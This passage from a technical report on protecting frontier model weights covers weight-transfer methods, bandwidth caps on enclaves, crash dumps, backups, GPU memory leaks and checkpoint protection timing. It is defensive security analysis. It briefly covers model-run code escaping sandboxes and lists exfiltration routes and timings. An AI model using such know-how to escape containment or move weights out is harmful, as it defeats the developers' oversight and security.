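
Direct memory transfer is faster still. Each trainer accelerator writes its pieces of the weights straight into the memory of the workers that need them. LMSYS reports about 1.2 seconds for a library from the search company Perplexity, again with the 1 TB version. vLLM (2026), another inference project, reports 7.53 seconds for the 2 TB version on 384 GPUs. *When Shards Fly* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining redundancy. If 512 workers need the same piece, simple direct transfer makes the trainers send it 512 times.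 The paper's system sends it once, and the workers pass it along a chain.

The transfer method determines which machines can read the weights. The Laguna report describes a system that sends data directly between accelerators, without passing through server memory or storage. *AsyncFlow* (2025) describes an alternative for asynchronous training that copies the weights into the servers' ordinary memory and sends them over the ordinary network. This lets the accelerators keep computing, but it leaves another complete copy where an administrator could read it. Workers that keep generating during an update may also need enough memory to hold two versions of the weights at once.

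Confidential computing should be less of a problem here than in pre-training. It blocks direct memory transfers between servers, so each worker accelerator would have to receive its 125 GB through encrypted buffers. At the 3.5 to 10 GB per second measured for Blackwell GPUs, that takes 13 to 36 seconds, a negligible part of a 3.9-hour step. The delay would matter more in runs with short steps. Xiao and colleagues cite production runs, described in the paper on the *WeightBridge* (2026) transfer library, in which GPUs were stalled on weight transfer up to 27 percent of the time even without encryption.

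### How to send only what changed

Full copies take too long to send over long distances. Jiang and colleagues needed 87.5 minutes to move a trillion-weight checkpoint between two Amazon cloud regions. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-weight model trained with volunteers' and partners' machines around the world. A system called SHARDCAST passed the weight files down a tree of web servers, and each 62 GB update took 14 minutes on average, according to Miahi and Belilovsky. Spreading copies this widely is fine if the developer intends to publish the model.

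Most of that data repeats what the workers already have. Trainers update a 4-byte version of each weight, but workers commonly use a 2-byte format that has only 128 values between consecutive powers of two. A typical update moves a weight by about 0.000003. A weight near 0.5 must move by about 0.002 to be sure of reaching the next 2-byte value, which would take around 650 updates in the same direction.

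*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on a model with 30 billion weights. At each step, over 99 percent of the 4-byte values changed, but only about 0.6 percent of the 2-byte values and 0.07 percent of the 1-byte values did. Jiang and colleagues found that 0.6 to 1.2 percent of the 2-byte values changed in six other models.

A sparse update contains only the changed values and their positions. The positions take space too. A 2-byte value with a 4-byte position takes 6 bytes, so changing 1 percent of the weights means sending 3 percent of the data. Hu and colleagues cut this to about 3.2 bytes per changed weight by recording the gaps between positions and compressing the values. Other results show similar savings:

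- Miahi and Belilovsky reduced a 14 GB update to 108 MB in runs over the public internet.
- The coding-software company Cursor reports in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that updates for a trillion-weight model compressed to "a handful of gigabytes".
- Jiang and colleagues cut the 87.5 minutes to between 150 and 300 seconds, even after assuming that 3 to 5 percent of the weights changed.

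Trainers need the old values to find out what changed, so many systems keep a complete extra copy. In Jiang and colleagues' design, this copy sits in the trainers' server memory and takes slightly more space than the model itself. Cursor's trainers also cache their previous upload. Trainers can avoid keeping this copy. Hu and colleagues compare the values just before and after each update and immediately delete the old ones, while *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describes a way to reconstruct the old values.

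Sparse updates are also less useful to an eavesdropper than full ones, because they reveal only the changed values, around 1 percent of the model. Jiang and colleagues mostly send a mask showing which bits of each value to flip, which reveals even less because nobody can apply it without the old value.

But sparse updates help a thief who already has an earlier version of the model. Cursor began with Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public, so the difference between the two models contains everything Cursor added. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a finding that reinforcement learning changes 5 to 30 percent of the weights over longer training. For the example model, 5 percent of the weights at 3.2 bytes each is 160 GB, about a third of the 0.5 TB copy that RAND assumes a thief would want. A developer whose starting model is public, or has leaked, should therefore calculate its outbound cap from the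 size of that difference.

### What adapters change

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes updates small by design. The developer freezes each matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, so that the model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million weights. With 16 columns in *B* and 16 rows in *A*, the two thin matrices, called the adapter, hold 320,000 weights, or 0.32 percent as many as *W*.

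At that rate, adapters for the whole example model would contain 3.2 billion numbers, or 6.4 GB at 2 bytes each. The real figure would probably be higher because mixture-of-experts models use many smaller matrices, for which adapters save less. Nearly every number in an adapter changes at each step, as Hu and colleagues note, so sending only the differences doesn't help.

Workers still need the frozen weights, but they receive them only once. After that, they receive only the adapter, which is useless to a thief without the frozen model. Training only the adapter limits how much the model can change. That may not matter for a modest improvement to an already capable model, but it could matter a great deal in a long run meant to teach new skills.

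The table compares the methods for the example model. All of them also leave a complete copy on each worker server.

| Method | Other complete copies | Where the weights are readable in transit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files | One or two per update, in storage | The storage system, unless the trainers encrypt the files |
| Broadcast or direct memory transfer | None that last | Accelerators and the links between them, unless encrypted |
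| Transfer through server memory | One on the trainers' servers | Servers, and the ordinary network unless encrypted |
| Sparse differences | Often one, to compare against | Wherever the differences travel, but only about 1 percent per update |
| Adapters | None after the first delivery | Only the adapter travels |

### Why the model's tools should run on other machines

Many tasks require the model to act. In a coding task, the model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model receives the output as text. Nobody reviews the command before it runs, and it might damage the machine or try to break out of it. If that machine is a worker server, a program that escapes its sandbox is on the same machine as a complete copy of the model.

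Cursor runs training, inference, task environments and evaluations as four independent services. Each environment is a small virtual machine with its own operating system, and a proxy controls its access to the internet. One cluster can hold hundreds of thousands of environments. The inference machines run the model and exchange only text and tool calls with the environments, so a program that escapes from an environment isn't on a machine with weights.

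The rest of Cursor's arrangement would break RAND's SL3 rule against third-party access. Another company, Fireworks AI, runs the inference machines in clusters in the United States and Europe, and the machines fetch each update from a shared Amazon storage bucket.

Thiergart and colleagues allow only signed programs to run in a Weight Enclave. Nobody can review and sign each program the model writes before it runs, so the environments that run those programs must be outside the enclave, while inference stays inside and only text passes between them. Some tasks don't need an environment. For example, a short signed program inside the enclave can check a maths answer, so nothing has to leave.

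For coding tasks, even the text may exceed the cap. A cap of 790 bytes per second lets 11 MB out during a 3.9-hour step. Jiang and colleagues collected 512 attempts per step in one test. If each attempt sent out 5,000 tokens of commands, at 4 bytes each, and the model's private reasoning stayed inside, the total would be 10 MB, nearly the whole cap. Compressing the text to a tenth of its size, as Rinberg and colleagues did, would allow about 5,000 attempts. A frontier run with 100,000 attempts per step would still send out 18 times what the cap allows.

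One solution would be to add a zone for environments beside the enclave. The enclave could send text to it at about 14 KB per second, enough for those 100,000 attempts after compression, and the 790-byte cap would apply to data leaving the zone. A thief would need 13 months to move a 0.5 TB copy of the weights into the zone and would then face the slower cap. The weakness is that the zone runs untrusted code by design, so the developer would have to assume that an attacker controls it and should probably erase its machines after every attempt.

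### Can weight updates cross the cap?

The cap rules out sending weights to workers elsewhere. If 1 percent of the 1 TB worker copy changes, the new values alone take up 10 GB, and sending them at 790 bytes per second would take about five months. By then, the run would be more than 900 steps ahead.

| One update | Size | Time to leave at 790 bytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full worker copy | 1 TB | 40 years |
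| 1 percent of the weights, with 2-byte positions | 30 GB | 14 months |
| 1 percent of the weights, values only | 10 GB | 5 months |
| Adapter for every matrix | 6.4 GB | 3 months |
| Cursor's compressed differences, taken as 5 GB | 5 GB | 10 weeks |
| Differences at the 8-bit rate that Hu and colleagues measured | 2 GB | 4 weeks |

An update would have to shrink to 11 MB, about a thousandth of a percent of the worker copy, to keep pace with training. Better compression is very unlikely to achieve that. Raising the cap to about 140 KB per second would allow a 2 GB update every step, but a thief could then take a 4-bit copy of the model in six weeks.

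### What the remaining options cost

If the workers are in the same enclave as the trainers, weight updates never cross the cap, so the cap does not delay them. The main drawback is the space and power the workers need. On racks like Microsoft's, 4,096 worker accelerators would fill 57 racks and draw about 8 megawatts, which a large site can supply. The developer also cannot borrow idle chips elsewhere.

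A developer short of space can use the same accelerators for training and for generating data. Moonshot did this for Kimi K2, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a reader's notes on the company's technical report. The accelerators can't train while they generate, so at every step they have to wait for the slowest attempts to finish.

**Sending weights to distant workers by courier.** Couriers must also carry the attempts back, which adds to the delay. Suppose a drive with new weights leaves once a day and takes eight hours to arrive. The workers use those weights for 24 hours, the attempts take another eight hours to travel back, and the trainers spend the next day learning from them. By then the weights that made the attempts are between 40 and 64 hours old, or 10 to 16 steps behind. That is more than the eight-step lag that was stable in Miahi and Belilovsky's tests. If the sites were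 an hour apart and exchanged drives every four hours, the lag would fall to two or three steps, but this would require six guarded round trips a day.

The attempts can't easily be sent back within the cap either. The trainers need the model's full reasoning, not just its commands. At 20,000 tokens each, 512 attempts come to 41 MB per step, almost four times what the cap allows. Compression would bring the text within the cap, but some developers need more than text. Cursor's inference machines also send back which experts handled each token in every layer. With 58 such layers and eight experts per token in each, that is over 460 bytes per token, more than 100 times the size of the text.

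**Training at every site and exchanging updates by courier.** Thiergart and colleagues suggest a daily exchange in which each enclave would have its own trainers and workers, so the workers would always get fresh weights from their own site. With 3.9-hour steps, a site would train alone for about six steps between exchanges. Miahi and Belilovsky tested a close equivalent, using DiLoCo with four groups of trainers and four to eight steps between exchanges. For most of the models, results on maths problems stayed close to those of fully synchronous training.

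This supports using couriers for reinforcement learning, but the evidence is still limited. The largest model tested had 7 billion weights and was trained with no delay between sending an update and applying it, whereas an eight-hour trip would add about two steps of delay. Faster steps would also reduce the advantage. With one-hour steps, each site would train alone for 24 steps, three times the longest interval tested.

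**Sending adapters.** The developer could ship the frozen weights to a second enclave once and send only adapters afterwards. An adapter for every matrix is too large for the cap, but one that covers a hundredth of the model's weights would be about 64 MB and could leave every 22 hours, or roughly every six steps. Sending it that often would use the whole cap, and training could change only a small part of the model. The second enclave would still have to send the attempts back. It makes more sense to send adapters on a courier's drive, because a thief who stole the drive and broke its encryption would still lack the frozen weights.

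## Which copies of the weights are left behind by accident?

Training clusters save some copies of the weights that nobody meant to keep. When a program crashes, a server may write its memory, including any weights in it, to a file. An old checkpoint may also remain because the job that should have deleted it failed first. RAND lists checkpoints left over from training and a researcher's copy that was meant to be temporary as examples of copies that nobody knows about.

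Encrypted checkpoints and restricted storage protect the copies a developer makes on purpose. An accidental copy may be unencrypted or stored where many more people can read it. If it ends up outside the protected area, the outbound cap no longer applies to it.

### What crash dumps contain

A crash dump is a copy of memory that a system saves after a failure so that engineers can find the cause. Dumps from a training run can contain weights.

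- When a program crashes, the operating system can save that program's memory to a file. A training program's memory includes the buffer with its latest checkpoint data. In the example run, that is about 5.9 GB of main weights and running averages per server.
- When the operating system itself crashes, a small backup system can start up and save the server's whole memory, including data from every program. Administrators can set it to skip the programs' data, which is usually enough to diagnose a fault in the operating system.
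- NVIDIA's debugging tools can save a GPU's memory after a failed calculation. They do this only if an engineer turns it on, and a smaller version leaves out the memory contents. A full dump from a server with eight 192 GB accelerators would take up 1.5 TB, including about 31 GB of working weights.

### Why the central dump store matters more than any single dump

In the example run, one accelerator holds about 0.2 percent of a copy of the model, and one server about 1.6 percent. RAND worried about the theft of a quarter of the weights but doubted that 1 percent would be useful enough to need protection. A dump from one server is therefore a fairly small loss.

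But a failure in a synchronous run seldom produces just one dump. When one server fails, the others wait for it, time out and shut down, and each can write its own dump. Operators often send all the dumps to one store so that engineers can compare them. After a single failure of the example run, the store could hold dumps from all 2,048 servers, and their checkpoint buffers would add up to a complete 12 TB checkpoint. With full accelerator dumps, the 64 servers that share one copy of the model would be enough to rebuild it, and 16 of those servers would hold about a quarter of the model.

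The store would also fill quickly. At Llama 3's rate of almost eight unexpected stops a day, an operator who kept a full set of dumps from every stop for a week would have about 54 complete copies of the weights in the store, compared with 102 in the example run's checkpoint storage. The real number would be lower because a server that loses power can't write a dump.

Many engineers need dumps for their work, so a dump store may well have looser permissions than a checkpoint store. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing security standards don't adequately cover access to checkpoints, and recommended treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system. The same should apply to any store that collects dumps from a whole run.

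### Microsoft's two accounts of a stolen key

The best-known theft linked to a crash dump involved a cryptographic key. In 2023, a China-based group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and access customers' email. *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explained how the group had probably obtained the key, and Microsoft revised the explanation six months later.

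According to Microsoft's September 2023 account, a system that signed login tokens crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump. These dumps should leave out sensitive data, but a race condition (a bug that depends on the timing of events) let the signing key into this one. Staff believed the dump was clean and, following normal practice, moved it from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the company's internet-connected network. A scan for leaked credentials there missed the key. The hacking group Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft called this the most probable way the group got the key, but it no longer had logs that could prove it.

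In March 2024, Microsoft said that it had not found any dump containing the key. The race condition had affected only whether the dump could leave the isolated network, not whether it contained the key. Microsoft also clarified that its 2021 rules had not prohibited moving dumps out of production, and that its current rules do. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors let the key out of the isolated network, and that the attackers then reached it in the debugging environment through the engineer's account.

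The case is therefore weak evidence that crash dumps leak secrets. But in both versions, the key probably moved from a well-protected network to a place where engineers debug software, and a training cluster could lose data in the same way.

Keys in dumps are especially dangerous for a developer that encrypts its checkpoints. A training server that crashes during a save could write the data key for its own shard into a dump. The restore service handles keys for every shard, so a dump from it could contain enough of them to open a whole checkpoint. The developer should turn dumps off there even if it keeps them elsewhere. The developer should also keep the logs of who read each dump for much longer than the dumps themselves. In Microsoft's first account, more than two years passed between the crash and the investigation.

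### What stays in server memory and on local disks

When a server runs short of memory, the operating system can move some data from memory to disk, which is called swapping. The data may stay there after the program ends, until something overwrites it. The operating system can't swap out the buffers that accelerators read directly, but it can swap out other copies, such as tables of weights that a program has just decrypted and is converting to another format. The simplest control is to turn swapping off. A program that runs out of memory then crashes, which is better than writing weights to disk without anyone knowing.

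The operating system also uses spare memory as a page cache, which holds copies of files that programs have recently read or written. These copies remain after the program finishes. Ordinary programs can't read a cached file without permission to open it, but an administrator can, and a dump of the server's whole memory may include it. Disk encryption doesn't protect these copies, because the cache holds the data without the disk's encryption. If the training program encrypts each shard before writing it, the cache contains only encrypted data.

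Local disks hold more, because some systems deliberately keep the latest shard on a solid-state disk for fast recovery, and evaluation jobs download complete checkpoints. A job usually deletes its files when it finishes, but a job that crashes may leave them behind. An evaluation machine that crashed during a test could therefore keep all 2 TB of the example model's weights, while a training server would normally keep only its own shard.

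### How weights end up in snapshots, telemetry and backups

An engineer investigating a fault, such as a sudden jump in the model's error, may save a snapshot of a layer's weights and gradients to examine later. Operators can also snapshot the complete state of a virtual machine, including its memory, before changing it. Unlike a checkpoint, a snapshot may have no retention rule, and the person who made it may be the only one who knows it exists. Developers can control these copies by letting only signed programs save weights and by giving every snapshot an owner and a deletion date.

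Telemetry, the measurements and logs that machines send out, usually contains very little weight data. An error message may include part of a weight table, and a chart of a layer's weight distribution reveals almost nothing about any single weight. Experiment-tracking services are a bigger concern because some can store model files, and one wrong setting could upload a checkpoint to another company's servers. RAND's SL4 measures include preventing third-party access, so at that level these services shouldn't receive anything directly from a training program. Instead, a small program inside the enclave can send out a fixed list of numbers and reject everything else.

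Backups copy whatever is on a machine, including files its owner has forgotten, and often keep them after the owner deletes the originals. In one of RAND's examples, attackers got Uber's user data from database backups that the company kept in a less secure environment.

The largest documented case in an AI group is Microsoft's exposure of 38 TB of private files. The company's AI researchers had published image-recognition models through a download link in a public code repository. Wiz, the cloud security company that found the mistake, reports in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the link gave access to the whole storage account instead of just the models. The account held backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, private keys and over 30,000 internal messages. Anyone with the link could also change or delete files, including the models that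 other people were downloading.

The link was public from July 2020 to June 2023. It was due to expire in October 2021, but somebody extended it to 2051. Wiz explains that the account still looked private to administrators because Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, keeps no record when a user creates a link of this type. Microsoft (2023) disabled the link two days after Wiz reported it, and said the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

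Neither company reported finding any unreleased model among the files, so this was at most a near miss for weights. But 38 TB could hold three full checkpoints of the example model, and the backups would have included any checkpoint either employee had kept on a workstation. RAND's SL2 rule that weights stay on servers addresses that risk. Within the enclave, the developer should exclude machines that handle weights from ordinary backups and back up only encrypted shards whose keys it can destroy.

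### What one job can leave in an accelerator for the next

If neither the hardware nor the software clears an accelerator's memory between jobs, the next job may be able to read data the previous one left there. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that this happened on some GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google confirmed the same flaw on some GPUs from Imagination Technologies.

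The leak affected local memory, a small and very fast area inside each of the GPU's compute units. The AMD card the researchers tested has only about 5 MB of it in total, but the GPU refills local memory many times while a model runs, so about 181 MB leaked over one chatbot answer. This was enough for the researchers to reconstruct another user's answer with high accuracy, even though the two users' programs ran in separate containers, which should have isolated them.

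The flaw exposed the model's answer much more than its weights. Sorensen and Khlaaf noted that even the last layer's weights were too large to steal completely this way, and their demonstration needed a model whose weights were already public. A thief would also need to run a program on the same GPU as the victim. The flaw is a poor way to steal a frontier model, but it shows that users can't assume a GPU clears its memory between programs.

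The vendors responded at different speeds:

| Vendor | Response |
|---|---|
| Apple | Fixed its A17 and M3 chips; an M2 laptop was still affected in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Released a firmware fix for some devices |
| Imagination | Released a fix to customers in December 2023 |
| AMD | Released a mode that clears data between programs, starting in May 2024 |
| NVIDIA and Arm | Said their GPUs were not affected |
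| Intel | Didn't reply; the researchers found no leak on two of its GPUs |

AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* explains that the new mode also stops programs from using the GPU at the same time, which slows down systems that rely on sharing. AMD leaves the mode off by default, so an administrator has to turn it on. In May 2024, AMD released the update that separates virtual machines on the MI300X, a data-centre accelerator. The equivalent for the older MI210 came out in June 2025.

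In February 2025, AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* reported that its Linux drivers didn't always clear global memory, the main memory that holds a model's weights. The flaw affected graphics cards for desktops and workstations, but AMD listed its main data-centre accelerators, from the MI100 to the MI300X, as unaffected. Version 6.10 of the Linux kernel fixed it. Similar problems have appeared in registers, the tiny storage areas that hold the numbers a GPU is working on. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* describes one leak, and in May 2026 AMD (2026) listed another fault in clearing registers.

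Because such faults keep appearing, operators should test whether clearing works. A test program can fill the memory with a known pattern, run the normal clearing step, and check whether any of the pattern remains. Accelerators can overwrite all 192 GB in well under a second, so clearing between jobs adds almost no delay. The test covers only memory that a program can read, and operators need to repeat it after every driver or firmware update.

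In a dedicated training cluster, the next job on an accelerator usually belongs to the same developer. At SL3, RAND also requires that machines storing weights not be used for less secure work, which removes most of the risk. Clearing accelerator memory matters more when a developer borrows accelerators for rollout workers and then returns them to customers or other teams.

### What leaves with failed drives and returned hardware

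Drives fail regularly in a large cluster. Assuming four solid-state drives per server and a 1 percent annual failure rate, about 12 drives would fail during the example run, which uses 2,048 servers for 54 days. A failed drive may no longer accept commands, including the command to erase it, even though its memory chips still hold the data. Returning the drive under warranty would give that data to someone else. RAND notes that several companies have failed to destroy data on drives before disposing of them.

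NIST's media sanitization guidelines, SP 800-88, describe three levels of erasure. Clearing overwrites the data with ordinary commands. Purging makes recovery infeasible even in a well-equipped laboratory, for example by erasing the key to an encrypted drive, which works only if the drive encrypted everything from the start. Destroying also makes the drive itself unusable, for example by shredding it.

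A developer with a protected area should therefore shred failed drives inside it and forgo any warranty credit. Failed accelerators are less of a concern because their main memory loses its contents without power. But accelerator boards and servers also have small chips that keep firmware and sometimes fault logs after the power goes off. An operator should check what those chips store before returning the hardware, or keep the hardware.

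### Which controls to put first

The strongest controls prevent readable copies from being created, because then nobody has to remember where they are. Controls that erase data are the next strongest. Searches are the weakest, because they find a copy only after somebody could have taken it.

| Control | What it covers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dumps turned off, or encrypted to a key held elsewhere | Crash dumps and the stores that collect them | A software update or a new tool turns dumps back on |
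| Servers without disks, or disk keys that disappear at restart | Swap, leftover files, failed drives | The disk key ends up in a dump |
| Clearing between jobs, with tests | Accelerator and server memory | The test can't reach some of the memory |
| Destroying drives | Drives that leave service | Somebody loses or steals a drive first |
| Searches for stray copies | Snapshots, backups and forgotten files | The search misses a copy, or staff dismiss the alert |

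A developer who keeps dumps can protect them by having the operating system encrypt each one before any of it reaches a disk. If the dumps use the same public-key arrangement as the checkpoints, an intruder on the server could read its current memory but not its old dumps. The dump store should be inside the enclave, like the checkpoint store.

Each server can create a random key at startup, keep it only in memory, and use it to encrypt everything it writes to local disk. When the server restarts or loses power, the key is gone and the old data becomes unreadable, including data on a drive that has failed. This also makes local checkpoint shards unusable after a restart, but a run that keeps copies in peer memory and in the checkpoint store can usually recover from those. Diskless servers avoid the problem but need enough memory for everything they would otherwise store locally.

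At SL2, RAND requires a developer either to prevent unauthorized copies or to search its network for them regularly. A search program can look for very large files, the readable headers of common weight formats, and shards that match the tags in a checkpoint's manifest. It would probably miss a copy converted to lower precision, and it can't recognize an encrypted one.

Both Microsoft cases show how searches can fail. Microsoft's scanner found the link to the 38 TB, but the company wrongly marked it as a false alarm. In the signing-key case, Microsoft reported limitations in its tools for finding leaked credentials. Searches are still a useful check on the other controls, because every copy they find means one of those controls has failed.

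### What engineers lose without dumps

A dump shows what every part of a program was doing when it failed. Without one, engineers have only the logs, which contain what somebody thought to record in advance. Dumps matter most for rare faults, because an error that appears once a week across 16,384 accelerators might take years to reproduce on a test machine with eight. Operators can often respond to a hardware fault by replacing the server, so dumps would probably help most with the 90 or so unexpected stops in Meta's Llama 3 run that had other causes.

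A crash dump keeps much of its value without the weights. Engineers usually start with the stack trace, a list of the functions running at the time of the crash, which takes up a few kilobytes. Linux lets a program mark memory that dumps should skip, so a training program could leave out its weight buffers and keep the rest. This isn't completely reliable, because a library may have copied some weights into unmarked memory.

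Even stack traces need some processing before they leave the enclave. If each of 2,048 servers produced a 10 KB trace, sending them all under the cap of 790 bytes per second would take about seven hours. Most would be nearly identical, since most servers would have been waiting for the one that failed. A program inside the enclave could group similar traces and send one from each group. Ten traces, or 100 KB, would take about two minutes to send.

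Some faults still require a full dump. The developer could load it on a dedicated machine inside the enclave after two people approve the release of the dump's key. A signed analysis program could then run fixed queries, such as which server stopped responding first or whether a table contains impossible values. Thiergart and colleagues already keep other work that needs the weights inside the enclave, so dump analysis would fit their arrangement.

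Ordinary debuggers conflict with RAND's SL3 interface rules and with the draft SL5 Standard's ban on interactive coding. But an engineer investigating an unfamiliar fault can't know every question in advance, and each new question would need another round of testing and signing. Debugging in the isolated room that RAND allows at SL3 would be faster, provided the room is inside the enclave and the developer allows an exception to the ban.

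## How much protection do intermediate and pre-release checkpoints need?

Strict confinement slows engineers down, so developers have reason to ask whether a model needs it before training has finished. The answer depends on what a thief could do by running the unfinished model or completing its training elsewhere.

### What a thief gains from an unfinished model

The computing power a thief saves is the easier gain to estimate, because the computation used in training rises in proportion to the number of steps. The example run uses 16,384 accelerators for 54 days, or about 21 million accelerator-hours. A thief who steals a checkpoint from halfway through saves half of that.

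The best-known evidence on how capability grows is the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 to more than 400 training runs. It splits a model's prediction error into a fixed part that training can't remove, a part that depends on the model's size, and a part that depends on the amount of training text. The last part is proportional to D^−0.28, where D is the number of training tokens. Halfway through the training text, this part is 2^0.28, or about 1.21, times its final size.

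| Share of training completed | Text-dependent error, compared with the finished model | Accelerator-hours saved | Time to finish on 1,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 57% higher | 4.2 million | 23 months |
| 50% | 21% higher | 10.6 million | 15 months |
| 80% | 6% higher | 17 million | 6 months |
| 100% | Same | 21.2 million | None |

By this measure, a model improves fastest early on, and a checkpoint at 80 percent is nearly as good as the finished model. The formula is a rough guide, because it comes from complete runs of much smaller models. Prediction error is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Developers usually shrink the weight updates towards the end of a run, which removes noise from the weights, so a checkpoint from the middle is probably somewhat worse than the table suggests. A thief could remove much of that noise with a little more training.

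Another way to judge an unfinished model is to compare it with older finished models. If the computing power used to train the best models grows fourfold a year, a checkpoint at 50 percent of its training has used as much as a finished model from six months earlier, and one at 20 percent has used as much as a finished model from 14 months earlier. The checkpoint would probably perform better than the older model because it benefits from newer methods and data.

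The optimizer state adds very little to the value of a stolen checkpoint. At its usual settings, Adam's longer-lived running average mostly reflects the last thousand or so steps. A thief without the optimizer state would need about that many steps to rebuild it, or nine hours of the example run. A thief who takes only the 2 TB of weights and not the other 10 TB of the checkpoint therefore loses less than 1 percent of the run.

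Finishing the training takes suitable data, working software and skilled staff as well as accelerators, so a criminal group would have little use for a checkpoint taken 20 percent of the way through the run. A state with a cluster as large as the developer's would save only 11 days by stealing it. The thieves who gain most from early checkpoints are therefore capable organisations that are short of accelerators. Checkpoints from the last part of the run are useful to all of these groups.

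### Why a weak-looking checkpoint can still be dangerous

Pre-training produces a model that predicts text well but is often poor at following instructions or working through hard problems. Post-training, which consists of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, brings out those abilities, sometimes cheaply. In a 2025 paper, DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning raised its V3 model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from about 16 percent to over 70 percent. DeepSeek put the cost of the resulting R1 model at about $294,000, compared with roughly $6 million for V3.

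That is about 5 percent extra for a very large gain, so a thief who steals a model at the end of pre-training may be close to having a much more capable one. Cursor's Composer 2, built on the public weights of Kimi K2.5, shows that further training can improve another developer's model. Since R1, developers have probably spent a larger share of their computing power on post-training, which makes checkpoints from that stage more valuable and post-training more expensive to reproduce.

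An unreleased model may also lack refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests and usually comes late in training. Developers sometimes keep a "helpful-only" version, which has had the rest of its post-training but little or no refusal training, to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Thieves can remove refusals from a released model too, so stealing an unreleased one mainly saves them that work. Missing refusal training matters more when an employee or tester with ordinary access misuses the model, because an internal test system may have no filters or account monitoring.

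### When should strict protection start?

A developer could apply its strictest rules from the first training step, after an evaluation finds dangerous capabilities, or once the run has used a fixed share of its computing power. The table compares these policies for the example run, assuming the model becomes dangerous halfway through, on day 27.

| Strict protection starts | Days under strict rules | Dangerous checkpoints written before it starts |
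|---|---|---|
| At the first step | 54 | None |
| After a two-week evaluation that begins on day 27 | 13 | About 1,060 |
| At 20 percent of the computing power | 43 | None |
| At 80 percent of the computing power | 11 | About 1,230 |

The 1,060 checkpoints are nearly alike, so a thief needs only one. The larger problem is that for two weeks the developer protects a dangerous model under rules meant for a harmless one, and it can't recall any copy stolen in that time.

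Evaluations may also take longer than two weeks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. The run would save about 2,100 checkpoints in those four weeks. An evaluation started on day 27 would finish a day after the run.

Developers can shorten the delay with automated tests at set points during training, which the Code also calls for. A six-hour test would leave only 19 checkpoints exposed, but a quick test is more likely to miss something, especially before post-training. Under the Code, evaluators should match the skills of the people who might misuse the model, including their ability to fine-tune it. For theft, that means testing what the checkpoint could do after a thief fine-tuned it. Pausing the run for a full evaluation would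 avoid the exposure, but the two-week pause would lengthen the example run by a quarter.

Starting protection late also creates practical problems that no test can fix. An intruder who gets into the cluster while security is loose may still be there after it is tightened, for instance in a server's firmware. The developer would have to rebuild the machines before trusting them, or move the run to a different cluster. The developer also can't construct a shielded building or replace 16,384 accelerators halfway through a run.

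A trigger based on computing power is much simpler to apply because the training program already counts its steps, but it is hard to choose the share of the run at which protection should start. Scher and Thiergart describe the size of a pre-training run as only sometimes a proxy for risk, and expect that rules may later have to focus on post-training or on how much computing power a model uses when it runs. A fixed percentage also ignores the size of the run. A new run that uses four times as much computing power as the last model that needed strict protection will match that model's total after 25 percent of the run, and newer methods could make it equally capable sooner. Setting the trigger at half the older model's total would start protection at 12.5 percent, or about day 7.

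For a run meant to produce a frontier model, the better policy is to apply the strict rules from the first step. Waiting has very little benefit, because the cluster has to meet the rules by the end anyway. The drawback of starting early is mostly that engineers find it harder to fix problems in the first week or so. The developer could relax the ban on interactive access during those first days, when the weights are nearly worthless, provided that the outer boundary stays in place and the machines are reloaded from signed software afterwards.

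A computing-power trigger is still useful as a backstop for runs that nobody expected to matter. But any model built from a protected model must also be protected starting with its first training step, because a short reinforcement learning run could otherwise produce the developer's most capable model without reaching the trigger.

### Who decides which models need protection?

RAND suggested that developers might in future choose security measures according to each model's assessed risk, or apply them by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. Most mid-run checkpoints have not been assessed, so the default would cover them.

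The draft SL5 Standard lets the developer decide which models need SL5 protection. Thiergart and colleagues define covered models as frontier models "passing capability thresholds designated by the organization as requiring SL5 protection". Read literally, a model that hasn't yet passed a threshold isn't covered, so a developer could train it outside a Weight Enclave and move it in once a test showed it had passed. That is very unlikely to be the intention, since under the draft, training takes place inside the enclave and developers are expected to prepare their buildings years ahead. A later version could make this clear by extending the definition to any run the developer expects to produce a covered model.

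Developers who follow the EU Code already have to make that kind of forecast. The Code requires them to define risk tiers for the dangers they track and to estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. It also requires a safety margin for later capability gains and for tests that miss some of what a model can do. A developer could use the same forecast to designate runs, treating a run as covered unless its model was very unlikely to exceed the tier.

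A weakness of letting developers decide which checkpoints need protection is that they also pay for that protection. A developer in a close race could set its thresholds high or run its tests late.

The companies' policies have mostly tied protection to measured capability. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework required safeguards before deployment for a model rated "High", and also during development for one rated "Critical", so a model rated High could finish training before the safeguards were due. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter security standard to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model needed it, which is close to RAND's idea of protection by default. But it announced the change with the model's release, so the example doesn't show how the company would treat a checkpoint in the middle of a run.

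### How two models leaked before or soon after release

Both leaks of leading models that RAND cites came from copies the developer had given to outsiders. In early 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models, which had up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted the weights for public download.

The Mistral case is closer to the problem of pre-release checkpoints. In January 2024, an unfamiliar model with 70 billion weights appeared online and performed surprisingly well. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. It was an older model that Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2 and had never meant to publish. People used the leaked copy even though compression had reduced its precision.

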